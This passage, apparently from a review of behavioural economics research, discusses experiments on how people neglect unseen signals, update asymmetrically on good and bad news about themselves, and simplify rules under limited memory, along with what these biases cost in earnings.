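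### Evidence that people do not see

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) tested whether people account for signals they do not see. Student participants estimated the average of 15 numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant and five computer players each received one of these numbers as a private signal. Those with signals above 100 joined one group and those with signals below 100 joined the other. The participant then saw the signals of the players in their own group, and always saw at least three signals. All participants knew these rules, and knew that any player whose signal they did not see had joined the opposite group.

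In one round, a participant with a signal of 130 saw three other signals, 130, 150 and 110. The two players whose signals the participant didn't see had to be in the low group, where the average signal is 70.

| How the participant treats the evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Averages only the four visible signals | 130 |
| Counts each missing signal as 70 | 110 |
| Also allows for the nine numbers that nobody received | 104 |
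| True value | 106 |

Participants fell into two distinct groups. Some allowed fully for the missing signals, while many others ignored them completely and often gave exactly the answer that this implies. The people who ignored the signals weren't just guessing. Most participants could work out the average missing signal when asked directly.

Participants had trouble noticing that the missing signals mattered. Enke compared two versions in which a participant in the high group could be certain that every missing signal was 70. In one, the visible signals could be 110, 130 or 150, and in the other they were always 130. More people ignored the missing signals when the visible ones varied, which made the arithmetic harder, although allowing for the missing signals was equally easy in both versions. A hint that drew attention to the unseen players led most people to the right method. Showing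 participants other people's conflicting estimates had almost no effect.

These results support part of Compte's case for untuned rules, which assumes that people don't know how signals arise. Enke's participants did know, and many still used the visible signals as if they hadn't been selected. Knowing the process may therefore be less useful than the standard models imply, unless something prompts people to apply that knowledge. But a rule that changes after a brief hint is less fixed than Compte's.

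The neglect also differs from useful censoring. A useful threshold removes signals because they are weak, whereas the participants left out signals because they were out of sight, even when those signals would have changed the estimate by 20. This bias cost them money. Enke gave a control group rough information about the missing signals, so that the Bayesian answer was the same in both treatments. The participants who had to infer the missing signals earned significantly less than the control group.

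### Good and bad news about oneself

Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, studied how people update beliefs about their own ability after noisy feedback. The exponents mentioned above, 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad, come from an earlier version of the study. A person with these exponents who starts at 50% and gets feedback that is right 80% of the time would move to 59% after good news and 44% after bad news, whereas Bayes' rule gives 80% and 20%.

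The small difference between the exponents is more harmful in the long run than the underreaction, which looks like the larger error. Because of that difference, a person with low ability can receive mostly bad news and still conclude that their ability is high. The next table gives the probability that a person reaches the wrong conclusion when they settle on the ability they think more likely.

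| Pieces of feedback | Bayes' rule, either ability | Exponents 0.27 and 0.17, low ability | Exponents 0.27 and 0.17, high ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 1.7% | below 0.001% |

If both exponents were 0.17, the errors would be the same as under Bayes' rule in every row. With the estimated exponents, people with high ability learn their ability faster than a Bayesian would, and people with low ability learn theirs more slowly. Frick and colleagues' efficiency index uses the slower of these two rates, and by that measure a person with this bias needs about 2.4 times as many signals as a Bayesian.

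It is doubtful that most people have this asymmetry. Coutts (2017) found the opposite, that people gave bad news more weight than good. The same pattern appeared for news that was neither good nor bad, which suggests it had little to do with protecting self-esteem. In *Belief updating*, Kai Barron found no asymmetry for financial outcomes. Updating was close to Bayes' rule on average, although individuals differed a great deal. Coutts agrees with Möbius and colleagues that people react too little overall. With many signals, this underreaction is harmless if it is equally large in both directions, so the serious long-run harm comes from the asymmetry, on which the evidence conflicts.

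Giving good news more weight than bad could still help people if it made them perform better, as it does for Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer. The exponents measure only how people's beliefs change, so they can't be used to tell whether those people benefited in this way.

### Limited memory and varied problems

None of the experiments described so far tests the central claim of the small-memory models, which is about sequences too long for the agent to remember in full. The basketball fans saw only four events in a row, and their previous answers stayed on the screen. In the card experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to one card with the same combined strength, as Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had found in 1992. A small memory is an unlikely reason for this underreaction because people had little to forget, although Wilson's agent also appears underconfident after a great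 deal of evidence.

A 2023 experiment by Banovetz and Oprea is closer to the theory. People simplified their decision rules to keep track of fewer states. These states correspond to the mental states in the memory models, so the finding supports the assumption that people limit how many they use. It does not show that people move between states in the way Wilson or Compte describes.

Other evidence also suggests that people fail to tune their responses to the problem. According to Augenblick and colleagues, Massey and Wu found in 2005 that people give a signal's content too much weight relative to the environment that produces it. An untuned rule would produce the same error. A 2024 study of financial markets by Kwon and Tang found more overreaction to kinds of news that had more extreme outcomes in the past. People may therefore judge how strong news typically is from the cases they have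 met, giving too much weight to the most striking ones.

People may also show the false certainty that helped one of the misspecified engineers learn faster. In Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), *Model Uncertainty*, participants estimated a company's value without knowing which of two models determined it. When the models were complex, they completely ignored the possibility that they had the wrong one. Such certainty helps only if the chosen model is close to the truth, and the finding doesn't suggest that people choose their models for that reason.

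To test censoring directly, an experimenter could show people a long series of signals one at a time, hide the earlier ones and ask for a decision at an unpredictable moment. Half the participants could be told to ignore weak signals, and the experimenter could then compare the two groups' earnings. To test the theory of untuned rules, an experimenter could train one group mostly on regular problems and another on a mix with many irregular ones, then give both the same new irregular problem. The first group should trust its memory too much, and the second should be more cautious.

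### What the biases cost

Payments in these experiments mostly reward accuracy, so people cannot expect to earn more from a distorted answer than from the correct one. Ba and colleagues paid a $10 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was within 3% of the Bayesian one. In the card experiment, a person's answer determined their chance of winning a bonus, which fell by the square of the error. Saying 83% when the correct answer was 90% reduced the chance by about half a percentage point. People therefore had little incentive to correct small mistakes, and the experiments could not show whether a mistake could help them.

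The measured errors would also seldom lower the engineer's welfare much. After a favourable 70% test, the perceived likelihood ratio of 2.17 leads to the same action as the correct 2.33 unless the threshold lies between them. With a 90% test the gap is wider, since the perceived ratio is 4.96 and the correct one is 9. At γ = 0.85 the threshold is 5.67, so an engineer with the average bias always repairs the machine and has welfare of 0.425 instead of 0.45.

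Over a long series of signals, the bias makes almost no difference. Suppose half of the engineer's tests are right 90% of the time and half 70%, and the engineer misreads both kinds according to the formula from the card experiment. The engineer's efficiency index is 0.274, compared with 0.277 for a full Bayesian, so the engineer needs about 1% more tests. This misreading treats evidence for the two states alike, whereas Möbius and colleagues' estimates are asymmetric.

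The argument for shrinkage is that, despite the small loss it causes, people would do worse if they took equally noisy perceptions at face value. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, the exponent equals the share of the squared error in log strength that remains after ideal shrinkage. An exponent of 0.76 would therefore mean that shrinkage removes about a quarter of that error. This figure comes from the model rather than from participants' earnings, and their shrinkage was not quite ideal. To measure the gain, an experimenter would have to record people's first impressions of each signal and calculate what they would have earned by acting on those impressions unchanged.
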